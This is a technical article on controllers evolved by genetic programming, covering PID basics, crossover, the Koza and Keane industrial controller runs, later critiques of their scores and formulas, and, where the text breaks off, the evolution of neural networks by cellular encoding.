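# Controllers discovered by genetic programming, and the difficulty of verifying and understanding them

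## Feedback controllers and how genetic programming writes them

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system, together with a desired value, into actions on that system. Examples include a car's cruise control and the program that moves a simulated robot's legs. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant. People design most controllers in use today from equations and experience. In genetic programming, a computer instead generates a population of small candidate programs, runs and scores each one, and breeds new candidates from the better ones by recombining and altering their code. Researchers have used this method since the 1990s to produce controllers, neural networks and decision programs for agents, and since 2023 they have increasingly had large language models write the alterations.

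Genetic programming produces a controller that no person wrote, and the main evidence that it works is a good score. Some of these controllers are a single line of algebra, far easier to inspect than a neural network with thousands of weights. Others are so tangled that nobody can explain why they score well. Some people therefore regard evolved controllers as a route to transparent machines, while others regard them as untrustworthy.

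### The feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a sensor measures the output of the plant, which is the system being controlled. Subtracting that measurement from the desired value gives the error. The controller turns the error into an action that changes the plant, and the sensor then measures again. *Automatic Synthesis of Both the Topology and Tuning of a Common Parameterized Controller* (Keane, Yu and Koza, 2000) gives cruise control as an example. The engine is the plant, the driver sets the desired speed, and the device keeps adjusting the engine according to the difference between the desired and actual speeds. The device doesn't need to know about hills in advance, because when the car slows on a slope, the error grows and the throttle opens.

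Feedback can make a stable system unstable, and it carries sensor noise into the plant. LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, lists these as the major drawbacks of feedback in its course slides on control.

Most industrial controllers are versions of one formula, the PID law:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the controller's output, e is the error, and Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed numbers called gains. The letters p, i and d stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Åström and Murray (2020), in their textbook *Feedback Systems*, describe the three terms as responding to the present, past and anticipated error. They cite a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used the PID law.

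The proportional term pushes harder the larger the error is. On its own it usually stops short of the target, because the push shrinks along with the error. In an example from Åström and Murray, proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave permanent errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change. Raising the gain shrinks the error but makes the plant swing more, and at a gain of 8 it becomes unstable.

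The integral term adds up past error and removes the steady error that the proportional term leaves. Suppose the controller's output and the error both settle to constant values. If that error were not zero, its integral would keep growing, so the output would not have settled. A loop with integral action that settles must therefore settle on the target, even if the plant is nonlinear.

The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Adding it to the proportional term makes the controller act on a straight-line forecast of the error Kd/Kp seconds ahead, so braking starts before the system reaches the target. Differentiation also magnifies sensor noise, and many engineers leave the term out. Åström and Murray report that among the controllers of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% had only the proportional and integral terms and 3.7% had all three.

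A computer that is to compare controllers needs a number for each of them. A common choice is the integral of time-weighted absolute error, or ITAE:

ITAE = ∫ t·|e(t)| dt

A lower ITAE (integral of time-weighted absolute error) is better. The factor t gives little weight to the unavoidable error at the start and more to error that lingers, so the same deviation counts ten times as much at ten seconds as at one second. Graham and Lathrop (1953), in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response*, examined eight mathematical criteria for judging how a system responds to a sudden change, as part of a US Air Force project on landing systems, and found ITAE clearly superior. A poorly chosen criterion can be badly misleading. Caltech's *Other Time Domain Specifications* gives the example of the plain signed integral of the error, which is zero for a system that oscillates forever, because the positive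 and negative errors cancel.

### How the breeding works

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) lists five choices a person has to make before a run: the terminal set, the function set, the fitness measure, the parameters of the run and the rule for stopping it. The terminal set holds the parts of a program that need no input of their own, such as a measured position or a constant. The function set holds the operations that combine them, such as addition, multiplication or an if-then. Together, the two sets define a small language, usually specific to the problem, and the search can find only programs that can be written in it.

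A program in this language can be pictured as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs or constants at the leaves. In much of genetic programming, the computer evaluates the tree, starting at the leaves, and takes the value at the root as the answer. The trees of Keane and colleagues instead represent a control engineer's wiring diagram. Their functions are blocks such as gains and differentiators, their terminals are signals such as the desired value and the plant's output, and all the blocks operate at once.

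Breeding cuts trees apart and joins the pieces at random, so every function must accept whatever any other part of a program can output. This requirement is called closure. Designers usually meet it by having everything return a number and by patching the operations that can fail. Protected division, for instance, typically returns 1 when the divisor is 0, and a robot's move-forward instruction does nothing when a wall is in front of it. As Poli explains in his lecture slides, if every program in the first population is valid and breeding preserves validity, then every program in the run is valid. However, the patches stay in the finished controller. If an evolved controller divides by a measurement that passes through zero, its output can jump, and anyone who later analyses the controller has to account for that.

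The run starts from random trees. The "full" method picks functions until every branch reaches a set depth, then ends each branch with a leaf. The "grow" method picks from both functions and leaves, so some branches end early. John Koza, the computer scientist who did most to establish genetic programming, proposed making half of the population each way over a range of depths, and this became the usual practice. Nearly all the resulting programs are very poor at the task, but some are better than others, which is enough for the run to start from.

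Next the computer scores each program by running it. For a controller, this means simulating the controller and plant together from one or more starting situations, called fitness cases, and adding up the results. This scoring procedure is the fitness function, and in most runs it is the only description of the task that the search uses. Scoring also takes up most of the computing time, which Poli and colleagues estimate as roughly the product of the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of fitness cases.

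Selection then determines which programs become parents. The most common method in 2008 was tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and picks the best of them. Because only the ranking within that group matters, one exceptional program cannot fill the next generation with its offspring. A mediocre program can still become a parent if it is drawn alongside worse ones.

Most offspring come from subtree crossover, which picks a random point in each of two parent trees and replaces the subtree at one point with a copy of the subtree at the other. Most nodes in a typical tree are leaves, so picking evenly at random would mostly swap single leaves. Koza therefore suggested picking functions 90% of the time and leaves 10%. Mutation changes a single program. It may replace a random subtree with a newly generated one, or swap one operation for another that takes the same number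 of inputs. Traditionally, crossover produced about 90% of the offspring and mutation about 1%, and the rest were unaltered copies of good programs. Poli and colleagues add that an even mixture of crossover and mutation also appears to work well.

Many systems let a program contain subroutines, which evolve along with it. Koza called them automatically defined functions. Keane and colleagues show how one works by writing an ordinary PID controller as a program tree. A subroutine subtracts the plant's output from the desired value, and the main program refers to it three times, once each for the proportional term (with a gain of 214), the integral term (1,000) and the derivative term (15.5). Subroutines don't guarantee a tidy structure, because the main program may never use them and a subroutine may contain only a single leaf.

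The cycle of scoring, selection and breeding repeats until a program meets a target score or the run reaches its limit, traditionally ten to fifty generations. The run then returns the best program found. Poli and colleagues recommend populations of at least 500 and note that many people use far larger ones. They also recommend capping program size, because evolved programs tend to grow during a run without a matching gain in score. The search is random throughout and is not guaranteed to succeed.

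### One crossover, worked through

In a simple example, a cart of mass 1 moves on a frictionless track. Its distance from the target is x, its velocity is v, and the controller's output u is the force on it, so the plant is x'' = u. The cart starts at rest at x = 1. The desired value is 0, so the error is −x, and the score is the ITAE over 10 seconds. A program that always outputs 0 leaves the cart at 1 and scores ∫ t dt = 50.

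Suppose that selection has picked two parents. Parent A is (−x) − 0 and parent B is −(2·v). Crossover picks the leaf 0 in A and the subtree 2·v in B, and swaps them. ("neg" in the diagram is the operation that reverses a sign.)

```
Parent A       Parent B       Child           Sibling

    −            neg             −              neg
   / \            |             / \              |
 neg  0           ×           neg  ×             0
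  |              / \           |  / \
  x             2   v          x 2   v
```

| Program | Force u | What the cart does | ITAE over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A: (−x) − 0 | −x | Swings between 1 and −1 without end | about 33.6 |
| Parent B: −(2·v) | −2v | Stays at 1 | 50 |
| Child: (−x) − (2·v) | −x − 2v | Closes in on the target without overshooting | about 3.0 |
| Sibling: −(0) | 0 | Stays at 1 | 50 |

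Parent A acts like a spring. It pulls the cart towards the target, but the cart arrives at full speed and overshoots, following x = cos t. Parent B acts like a brake, so it has no effect on a cart that is standing still. The child combines the two, and its cart follows x = (1 + t)·e^(−t). After five seconds the cart's distance from the target is about 4% of what it was at the start, and the ITAE is just under 3. In PID terms, the child has Kp = 1, Kd = 2 and no integral term, with the proportional part coming from Parent A and the derivative part from Parent B. The other offspring of the same crossover is useless, and most systems do not produce it because they keep only one offspring per crossover.

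Parent B scores the same as a program that does nothing. Its useful subtree, 2·v, does not raise its score and reaches the child only because selection gives low-scoring programs some chance to reproduce.

The example also required luck. Each parent can be cut at four points, so there are sixteen ways to put a piece of B into A. Only two improve on A. One is the swap above, and the other inserts the leaf v alone, which gives −x − v and a score of about 2.8. The other fourteen score 50 or worse, and in four of those the cart accelerates away from the target. Under Koza's 90/10 rule, the swap in the example has a probability of about 2%, so a swap like it is likely to happen somewhere in a population of thousands.

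The choice of terminals also mattered. Without the velocity v in the terminal set, every possible controller would have been a function of position alone. Such forces conserve energy on this plant, so no program could have brought the cart to rest at the target, however long the run.

The choice of score also mattered. Over the same 10 seconds, the signed integral of the error has a magnitude of about 0.5 for parent A and 2.0 for the child. A search that minimized this magnitude would have kept parent A, which swings endlessly, and discarded the child, which solves the problem.

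### Tuning, gradients and structure

Engineers already had automatic ways of improving controllers, such as tuning, which adjusts the numbers in a fixed design. Genetic programming can also add terms to the design, which both of the cart's parent controllers needed. NPTEL's *Feedback controller*, a module from an Indian programme of online engineering courses, treats tuning as an ordinary optimisation problem of choosing the controller's parameters to minimise the integral of the error. Parent A has one constant to tune, the 0. Changing it shifts the centre of the swing, but no value brings the cart to rest at the target. Parent B has the constant 2, and no value of it ever moves the cart.

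Once the right terms are in place, the controller needs tuning. The child's ITAE depends on its damping ratio, a measure of how quickly a swing dies away. *The ITAE Performance Criterion for Optimizing the Transient Response*, a textbook section, puts the best ratio for a second-order system at 0.7; the child's is 1. Lowering its constant from 2 to 1.4 gives the best ratio and cuts the ITAE from 3.0 to about 2.0. Practical systems choose terms and tune constants in the same run. Keane and colleagues, for example, devoted a fifth of their breeding operations to small random changes in constants.

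Gradient training, the usual method for neural networks, is closer to tuning than to crossover. It calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would affect the score, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves it. This is very efficient, even with millions of weights, but someone has to fix the network's layout beforehand, and the score has to vary smoothly enough for the calculation to make sense. In the cart example, crossover added the damping term c·v to the design. Gradient training could have found the value of c, but only if an engineer had first put the term there. Genetic programming requires only that each program run and return a score, but with so little information it needs a very large number of trial runs.

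### Origins and other encodings

People have tried to make computers write programs by trial and error since at least 1958, when Richard Friedberg of IBM had a machine make random changes to short programs and favour instructions used in successful runs. The results were poor. In 1985 Nichael Cramer published small programs evolved in two languages he designed for the purpose, using an early form of the tree-based method. Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* established the field and applied one procedure to problems from many areas, including control. Koza had studied under John Holland, whose genetic algorithms bred strings of symbols in much the same way.

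Koza deliberately left mutation out of the 1992 experiments. According to Poli and colleagues, he wanted to show that genetic programming did not need it and was not just a random search. In later comparisons, mutation with hill climbing did as well as crossover or better on several simple problems, and one study found that which worked better depended on the problem and on the details of the system. The approach as a whole seems to require selection by score, but the method of producing variants can be replaced.

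Linear genetic programming represents a program as a list of instructions instead of a tree. The instructions read from and write to a few memory registers, much like the machine code that processors execute. Some systems evolve actual machine code, which can run several orders of magnitude faster than trees because it needs no interpreter. Instructions that have no effect are also easy to find in a list, so a person can delete them.

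Grammar-based systems let the designer write rules for what counts as a legal program, for example that every candidate must have the form a·sin(b·t). In grammatical evolution, a widely used variety, each individual is a list of whole numbers, and each number picks one option from the next rule. If a rule has two options, numbered 0 and 1, and the next number is 7, the system divides 7 by 2 and uses the remainder, 1, to pick the option. Mutation can change the numbers freely, and every complete program will still follow the grammar. Such rules narrow the search, but Poli and colleagues caution that they may also block the intermediate programs through which a good solution would have evolved.

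Cartesian genetic programming, which Julian Miller developed, represents a program as a graph. Each individual is a list of whole numbers in small groups, and each group specifies one node's operation and the positions from which it takes its inputs. Several later nodes can use the same result, which a tree would have to recalculate each time, and some nodes connect to nothing. The traditional form of the method relies on mutation.

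### Three questions about an evolved controller

In the cart example, a controller with a better score is not necessarily a better controller. The program −100x − 14v has the same damping ratio as the tuned child but acts ten times as fast, and its ITAE is about 0.02, a hundred times better. However, it starts with a force of 100, compared with 1 for the child. ITAE contains no term for force, energy or wear, so a search that used it alone would rank the more violent controller first. Designers can add such terms, as Keane and colleagues did with penalties for noise and for a thin stability margin, but they have to think of each one beforehand.

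People can read the child, which is a spring and a brake. But even in this small example, parent A included a subtraction of 0, which did nothing, and evolved programs of realistic size can contain a lot of such code. Poli and colleagues warn that subroutines evolved in real applications are typically complex and can be very hard to understand. They also report that systems with types or grammars often produce programs that are easier to understand, so readability depends partly on decisions the designer makes before the run.

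The child's score of 3.0 comes from one starting position and ten simulated seconds, so it is not evidence of how the controller handles a cart that starts elsewhere or is already moving. For this controller, a short proof covers those cases. The quantity x² + v² changes at the rate −4v², so it never increases, and the cart can stay still only at the target. The cart therefore comes to rest there from any starting position and velocity. But the proof holds for the equation x'' = u, and a real cart has friction, delays and a motor of limited strength. There is no such short proof for a program with dozens of nodes and several protected divisions, controlling a plant that exists only as simulation code.

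A designer could instead try to build the proof into the language. Poli and colleagues mention the extreme case, a type system so expressive that every program of the right type is certain to meet its specification. The random programs of the first generation would then all have to be solutions already, so all the difficulty of the problem would lie in generating them.

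## Evolving the structure and settings of an industrial controller

Koza's group began with controllers for single plants, with one design for a plant with two lags and another for a plant with three. A lag is a stage that responds gradually, as a tank of water does when someone turns up the heater under it. In *Automatic synthesis of both the control law and parameters for a controller*, Koza, Keane and colleagues (2000) added a five-second delay to the three-lag plant. In *Evolution of a Controller with a Free Variable using Genetic Programming*, Koza, Yu and colleagues (2000) then evolved a controller containing a variable. Keane and colleagues later looked for one design that would suit two whole families of plants. Its settings would be formulas, so an engineer could fit it to a new plant by measuring four numbers.

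Both families come from a 1995 book on PID control by Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund, who considered them typical of industrial processes. In control notation, s stands for differentiation, 1/s for integration and 1/(1 + s) for a single lag. The first family strings n identical lags together:

G(s) = 1 / (1 + s)^n, with n = 3, 4 or 8

The second has four lags, each faster than the one before:

G(s) = 1 / [(1 + s)(1 + αs)(1 + α²s)(1 + α³s)], with α = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7

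Four measurements describe a plant to the controller:

- Ku, the ultimate gain, is the lowest gain in the feedback path that makes the plant oscillate.
- Tu, the ultimate period, is the period of that oscillation.
- L, the dead time, is how long the plant takes to begin responding.
- Tr, the time constant, measures how gradually it responds after that.

Åström and Hägglund had already published formulas that turn such measurements into PID settings. Their design was the benchmark because it outperformed the standard 1942 rules on every plant in their plant families.

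### A wiring diagram written as a program

Each program in the run combined two small languages. One described the wiring diagram with thirteen kinds of block, including a limiter that holds a signal between −1 and 1, and a program could use the controller's own output as a signal. The other did arithmetic on constants and on Ku, Tu, L and Tr to calculate the setting of a block, so a gain block could have a setting such as ln(Ku) instead of a fixed number. The breeding operations kept the two languages separate, so a signal could never appear where a number belonged.

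A signal in a wiring diagram often goes to several places, and each reference to a subroutine adds another wire carrying its signal. A subroutine can also create a loop by referring to itself, which programmers call recursion. In a wiring diagram, this means that the output of a group of blocks returns to the group's own input, which engineers call internal feedback. The programs in the first generation had no subroutines. Those in later generations could acquire up to five through the 6% of breeding operations that created, copied or deleted subroutines.

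To score a program, the software converted the tree into a circuit description, attached the plant and the outer feedback loop, and ran the result in SPICE, an electronic circuit simulator. Koza, Keane and colleagues explain in their patent on the technique, *Method and apparatus for automatic synthesis controllers*, that the equations of circuits also apply to many other control problems. A circuit simulator can therefore represent a furnace or a motor.

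### Forty-eight tests

The score was the sum of 48 penalties, so lower was better. Thirty-six came from running each of the six plants with six pairs of signals. In a typical run the desired value jumped at the start, and a disturbance was present in the controller's output from time 10·Tu onwards. The penalty was a form of ITAE, the time-weighted error score:

penalty = (1/Tu²) · [ B · ∫ t·|e| dt + C · ∫ (t − 10·Tu)·|e| dt ]

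The first integral covers the first ten periods and the second covers the next ten. B and C divide out the heights of the two signals, and the division by Tu² keeps slow plants from dominating the total. The jumps ranged in height from a millionth of a volt to one volt. A controller made only of linear blocks would get the same penalty at every height, so the range mainly exposed programs that used nonlinear blocks to do well at one height. If a penalty was worse than the Åström–Hägglund controller's, the software multiplied it by 20.

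Six more tests measured the stability margin of each plant's loop by its maximum sensitivity, Ms. This is the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a steady oscillation at any frequency. A high Ms means a small change in the plant could make the loop unstable. The penalty was zero for Ms below 1.5 and 2·(Ms − 1.5) for Ms between 1.5 and 2. Above 2, it rose ten times as steeply.

The last six tests measured how much high-frequency sensor noise reached the plant's output. A controller received no penalty if the loop reduced the noise by more than 40 decibels, a factor of 100. Otherwise, the penalty was a tenth of a point for each decibel below 40, rising to a full point for each decibel below 20. For both the stability and noise tests, the software multiplied the penalty by ten if the Åström–Hägglund controller had done better. A program that SPICE could not simulate received a penalty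 of 10⁸.

### The run and its result

Keane and colleagues used a population of 100,000, split into 1,000 groups of 100, with one group on each processor of a home-built cluster. After each generation, some programs migrated to neighbouring processors. Scoring one candidate took about 6.7 seconds. The researchers watched the run and stopped it by hand when the best score levelled off.

The best program in the random first generation scored 14,530.8. The best program of the run appeared in generation 217 and scored 14.996. By then the cluster had evaluated 21.8 million candidates in 40.58 hours.

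| Plant | ITAE, step | ITAE, disturbance | Ms | Noise reduction (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lags | 1.93 / 2.75 | 1.15 / 1.28 | 1.66 / 2.11 | 41.3 / 43 |
| 4 lags | 4.60 / 8.5 | 6.64 / 7.6 | 1.80 / 2.08 | 54.2 / 58 |
| 8 lags | 27.4 / 49.7 | 74.2 / 78 | 1.69 / 1.87 | 85.8 / 90 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.037 / 0.051 | 0.0055 / 0.006 | 1.59 / 1.9 | 35.2 / 40 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.436 / 0.945 | 0.498 / 0.522 | 1.72 / 2.07 | 47.5 / 50 |
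| α = 0.7 | 1.40 / 2.9 | 1.99 / 2.23 | 1.77 / 2.07 | 52.2 / 55 |

Averaged over the six plants, the evolved controller's ITAE was 58% of the Åström–Hägglund controller's after a step in the desired value and 91% after a disturbance, and its maximum sensitivity was 85% of the Åström–Hägglund controller's. It reduced noise less on every plant, by 2 to 5 decibels. On five plants this did not affect its score, because the reduction was still above 40 decibels and any further reduction would not have improved the score.

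On the sixth plant, with α = 0.2, the evolved controller missed the 40-decibel noise-reduction target. The paper does not break down the final score, but applying the penalty formulas to the published results gives roughly 7.7 points from the 36 timed tests, 2.5 from the stability tests and 4.8 from this miss. Even with a tenfold penalty on the miss, the run produced a controller that traded away some noise reduction on that plant.

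These figures come from the same six plants that guided the search. The paper reports no results for other members of the two families, such as a chain of five or six lags, and it describes only one run. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the search optimised its score, but weaker evidence that the formula works across both families.

The winning program had a main branch of 10 nodes and subroutines of 22, 38, 3, 19 and 3 nodes. The main branch called the first subroutine, which called the second. Nothing called the other three, so 25 of the 95 nodes had no effect. The working part fed the controller's output back into the controller. When Keane and colleagues simplified the algebra, they found an ordinary PID controller with formulas for its gains.

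The internal feedback seems to have supplied the integral term. Suppose a controller adds its own output U, passed through a lag, to some other signal A:

U = A + U / (1 + Tu·s), which rearranges to U = A · (1 + 1/(Tu·s))

The term 1/(Tu·s) is an integrator. The function set already contained an integrator block, but the evolved controller produced the same effect with a lag and a loop.

### Doubling the plant's gain

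Two of the three gains in the simplified controller have short formulas:

Kp = ln(Ku) · [Tu + Tr·(1 + ln Ku)] / Tu

Kd = Tr · ln(Ku)

The formula for Ki is longer and also uses L. The logarithm is a weak point because it becomes negative when Ku is below 1. That never happened during the run. All six plants have a static gain of 1, meaning a constant input of one unit eventually produces an output of one unit. Each lag makes an oscillation smaller, so sustaining one takes a feedback gain above 1. The same holds for every other plant in the two families.

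Real plants often have other gains. For example, a heater that is twice as powerful doubles the plant's gain and halves Ku. Keane and colleagues did not test such a case, so the calculation below is new and uses their printed formulas.

The eight-lag plant oscillates at the frequency where its lags together delay the signal by half a cycle, or 180°. Each lag contributes 22.5°, which puts the frequency at tan 22.5° = 0.414. At that frequency the eight lags shrink the signal by a factor of (1 + 0.414²)⁴ = 1.88, so Ku is 1.88 and Tu is 15.2. Doubling the plant's gain brings Ku down to 0.94 and leaves the timing unchanged. With Tr at roughly 2.1 and L at roughly 4.3, the gains are as follows:

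| | Original plant | Doubled plant, evolved formula | Doubled plant, correct scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kp | 0.78 | −0.07 | 0.39 |
| Ki (estimate) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Kd | 1.33 | −0.13 | 0.67 |

The last column halves the original controller gains, which exactly offsets the doubled plant gain, so the loop behaves as it did before. The evolved formula's integral gain is about right, but its other two gains have the wrong sign. When the desired value rises, the controller therefore pushes the plant the wrong way at first, and the integral term has to bring it back.

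With these estimates, the loop remains barely stable. It oscillates with a period of about 37 time units, and each swing is about three-quarters the size of the one before. Unless someone retunes it, the new loop becomes unstable if the plant gain rises by a factor of more than about 1.2, compared with about 2.6 for the original loop.

If the plant's gain triples instead, the loop is unstable. Ku is then 0.63, its logarithm is −0.47 and Kp is about −0.5. The roots of the following equation determine how the loop moves:

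s·(1 + s)⁸ + 3·(Kd·s² + Kp·s + Ki) = 0

Every motion dies away only if all the coefficients of this polynomial have the same sign. The coefficient of s⁹ is 1, but the coefficient of s is 1 + 3·Kp, or about −0.5. At least one motion therefore does not die away, whatever the value of Ki.

The evolved program may have behaved differently from the printed formula. The software interpreted each block's setting as a positive number between 0.001 and 1,000, so it might have replaced a negative gain with a small positive one. But an engineer would copy the formula, and near Ku = 1 the proportional and derivative gains are close to zero in either case.

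None of this contradicts the paper's claim, which covers only two families of plants with a gain of 1. An engineer can easily correct for a different gain by measuring the plant's static gain, calculating the settings as if it were 1, and then dividing the controller's output by the measured gain. However, nothing in the formula shows that this step is necessary. A search that had included plants with different gains would have penalised the logarithm.

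### The two-lag controller and its missing limits

The group's earlier two-lag run did vary the gain. Its plant was K/(1 + τs)², with K between 1 and 2 and τ between 0.5 and 1. The best controller, from generation 32, had a much lower ITAE than a PID controller from Richard Dorf and Robert Bishop's control textbook. Soltoggio (2004), in *A Comparison of Genetic Programming and Genetic Algorithms*, rebuilt both controllers in simulation to find out why. The table gives the results for K = 1 and τ = 0.5, including those for a PID controller that Soltoggio retuned.

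| | Textbook PID | Evolved | Retuned PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITAE (mV·s²) | 49.0 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| Rise time (ms) | 391 | 239 | 210 |
| Deviation after a load disturbance (mV) | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Largest control signal (V) | 8.6 | 19.4 | 36.0 |
| Fastest change in control signal (V/s) | 460 | 1,927 | 8,761 |
| Bandwidth from feedback to output (rad/s) | 57.6 | 3,070 | 435 |

The evolved controller was faster because it drove the plant harder. The original specification capped the control signal at 40 volts but did not limit how fast the signal could change. It also did not limit the bandwidth, which measures how readily the loop responds to rapid changes in the sensor signal, including noise. The evolved controller used a second derivative of the feedback signal, which in theory gives it infinite bandwidth. No real device can have infinite bandwidth, and Soltoggio had to add a filter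 to simulate the controller.

Soltoggio retuned the PID by doubling a design parameter that sets the strength of the control action, limiting the integral term and adding a gain of 3 on the feedback signal. With this rough adjustment, the PID beat the evolved controller on every performance measure. Because it used an even stronger control action, the result does not prove that PID is the better structure. It does undercut the original comparison, since most of the gap between 49.0 and 19.8 could have come from allowing a stronger control action rather than from a new structure. Soltoggio concluded that the evolved controller and the textbook PID were not comparable, and that such heavy use of the actuator would be unsuitable for most industrial applications.

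Soltoggio also used a genetic algorithm to evolve lists of 11 numbers for a PID controller with a fixed layout and several filters. This time the control signal could change by no more than 10,000 volts per second. In the best design, the signal jumped between the 40-volt limits at that maximum rate. For K = 2 and τ = 0.5, its ITAE was 2.8, against 19.9 for the controller from genetic programming. When Soltoggio added sensor noise, the control signal of the early candidates fluctuated so violently that it might have damaged a real plant. The search then found filter settings that smoothed the signal. So the same kind of search that exploits a missing limit can also work within one, once somebody adds it to the simulation or the score.

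Koza's group could make the same reply. Koza and colleagues note in their patent that designers commonly limit the control signal. *Method and apparatus for automatic synthesis of controllers*, a follow-on patent by Koza, Keane and colleagues, lists limits on control variables and bandwidth among the constraints its method can satisfy. The 48-part score was a partial step in this direction, since it penalised noise and thin stability margins.

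But that score still didn't protect the actuator. It measured noise at the plant's output, after the plant's lags had smoothed it, so a controller could shake a valve constantly without penalty as long as the temperature stayed steady. It also didn't penalize large control signals. In the tests, the desired value rose to its new level in one millisecond. For a one-volt step on the eight-lag plant, the printed formula has a derivative gain of about 1.3, so the derivative term alone would reach roughly 1,300 volts during that millisecond, and any real actuator would clip that signal.

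The spike may also partly explain why the evolved controller's advantage was much larger for steps than for disturbances. The Åström–Hägglund design applies a separate weight to the desired value in its proportional term, which lets an engineer soften the response to a sudden change in that value, whereas the evolved PID law reacts to the full change.

### Patents and the "human-competitive" claim

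Albert Callender and Allan Stevenson of the British company Imperial Chemical received a US patent on the PID controller in 1939. Keane and colleagues point out that their evolved controller falls within the patent's claims, and they treat this as evidence of the method's power. To be patented in the US, an invention must not have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. The search rediscovered such an invention, so in their view it met the computer scientist Arthur Samuel's 1983 criterion for artificial intelligence, which was to get machines to behave in ways that people would assume to involve intelligence. Koza's group called results of this kind "human-competitive" and later counted 36 of them across several fields, 21 of which matched earlier patented inventions.

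The argument has some force, because the researchers did not require the search to produce a PID controller. It could combine thirteen kinds of block in an enormous number of ways. The gain formulas were also new.

However, the patent test concerns what was obvious to engineers in the 1930s, and the search had a much easier starting point than they did. Its function set already included gains, integrators, differentiators and adders, which are all the parts of a PID controller. The search also had an accurate simulator and a score that penalised any result worse than the best published PID design. Callender and Stevenson had to recognise that proportional, integral and derivative actions were the ones worth combining. Keane and colleagues also report that the evolved gains were very close to Åström and Hägglund's, so the search ended near a known design.

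The group bases its claim to new inventions on later controllers. In *Automatic Synthesis Using Genetic Programming of an Improved General-Purpose Controller for Industrially Representative Plants*, Keane, Koza and Streeter (2002) report an evolved controller that outperformed the Åström–Hägglund rules on the plants for which those rules were designed. In a later patent, *Apparatus for improved general-purpose PID and non-PID controllers*, Keane, Koza and Streeter (2005) claim a PID controller with better settings and describe three controllers with other structures. They tested these on up to 30 plants from the original families and checked them on 18 additional ones, which was a fairer test than the six plants used in 2000.

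The improved PID controller is a small correction to the human design. Its proportional gain is:

Kp = 0.72·Ku·e^(−1.6/Ku + 1.2/Ku²) − 0.001234·Tu − 0.000006

The first term is Åström and Hägglund's, and the search found the rest. For the eight-lag plant, the first term is 0.81 and the correction is −0.02. If that plant's gain doubles, this formula works better than the earlier one. It gives a Kp of 0.46, which is positive and close to the 0.40 that correct scaling would give. But if the gain triples, it gives 0.72, above the 0.63 at which the plant starts to oscillate under proportional control alone. So this formula too is reliable only for plants whose static gain is near 1.

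The other three controllers in the patent take the output of a complete Åström–Hägglund controller as an input and add blocks around it. Keane and colleagues describe one with twelve adders and subtractors, three lags and a controller output that feeds back to seven points inside the controller. Another has eight lags, one of them set by a formula that nests logarithms and powers of the four plant measurements several layers deep. In the third, one gain block determines how much the added blocks affect the output. If its gain were zero, the output would be (10·A + R)/11, where A is the output of the Åström–Hägglund controller and R is the desired value. These designs may be new and may perform better, but most of the control knowledge in them comes from people.

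A patent is also weak evidence that anyone uses the invention. Google Patents lists the 2003 patent on the method and the 2005 patent on the controllers as expired, the second because of unpaid fees. The unpaid fees suggest that the owner did not expect much more income from that patent, though owners let patents lapse for many reasons.

### Use outside the simulator

The evidence for all of these controllers comes from simulation. None of the group's papers and patents described above reports an evolved controller running in a factory. Soltoggio wrote in 2004 that conventional control engineering had not fully considered evolutionary methods, which often came without proofs of stability or guarantees of reliability. Computing time was another obstacle. The two-lag run took 44.5 hours on 66 processors, whereas the textbook method needed a few calculations by hand. Soltoggio's genetic algorithm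 ran on a laptop, but someone who knew enough control theory had to choose the layout.

Later researchers have tried to build engineering requirements into the search. In *Automatic Design of Robust Optimal Controller for Interval Plants Using Genetic Programming*, Chen and Lu evolve controllers for plants whose parameters are known only to lie within certain ranges. They use Kharitonov's theorem, which in its basic form reduces a check of infinitely many polynomials to a check of four. A range that included the plant's gain would guard against the kind of failure that the logarithm causes. For process plants, researchers have designed a water-turbine controller with Cartesian genetic programming, which they chose because it needs less computing than the tree-based method. They compared their controller with a PID controller tuned by a genetic algorithm.

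Some of the clearest laboratory uses are in fluid dynamics. Since the mid-2010s, several groups have evolved control laws directly on flows in wind tunnels and water tunnels, for example to make two streams mix faster or to shrink the region of reversed flow behind a step. Each candidate briefly controls real air jets or other actuators, and is scored using measurements from sensors in the flow. This suits turbulent flows, which take a lot of computation to simulate accurately, and it prevents candidates from exploiting errors in a simulator. The actuators also limit force and speed, so a candidate cannot score well by demanding something they can't deliver, such as 1,300 volts. The researchers still have to decide what the sensors should measure and how heavily to penalize the actuators' energy use.

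## Evolving neural networks and decision programs for agents

An industrial controller usually reads one measurement and adjusts one valve or motor, whereas a program that plays a video game receives thousands of pixels and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. Such a program is called an agent, and its controller, the rule that maps its observations to actions, is called its policy. Researchers have evolved policies both as neural networks and as explicit decision programs, which pick an action using arithmetic and comparisons.

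### Networks written as trees

A neural network consists of units that each multiply their incoming signals by weights, add the results and send out a signal that depends on the sum. The simplest units output 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

In 1991 Koza and James Rice represented neural networks directly as program trees. One function represented a unit, another represented a weighted connection, and arithmetic functions below the connection calculated its weight. A rule restricted which functions could appear below which others, so crossover always produced a working network. Genetic programming could therefore change the weights and the wiring in a single run, and it found a network that adds two one-bit numbers.

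The drawback is that a tree has to duplicate anything needed in more than one place. A walking robot with six identical legs would need six copies of the same wiring, and the search would have to find each one separately.

### Growing a network cell by cell

Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding, from the early 1990s, evolves instructions for growing a network instead of a description of the finished one. Growth starts from a single cell connected to the inputs and the output. Each cell executes one instruction at a time, and some instructions make it divide. When a cell divides, one new cell follows the upper branch of the program and the other follows the lower branch.

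The program below uses a simplified version of Gruau's instructions. New links have a weight of 1 and thresholds start at 0.

```
SEQ
├── PAR
│   ├── END
│   └── RAISE ── END
└── WAIT ── NEGATE ── END
```

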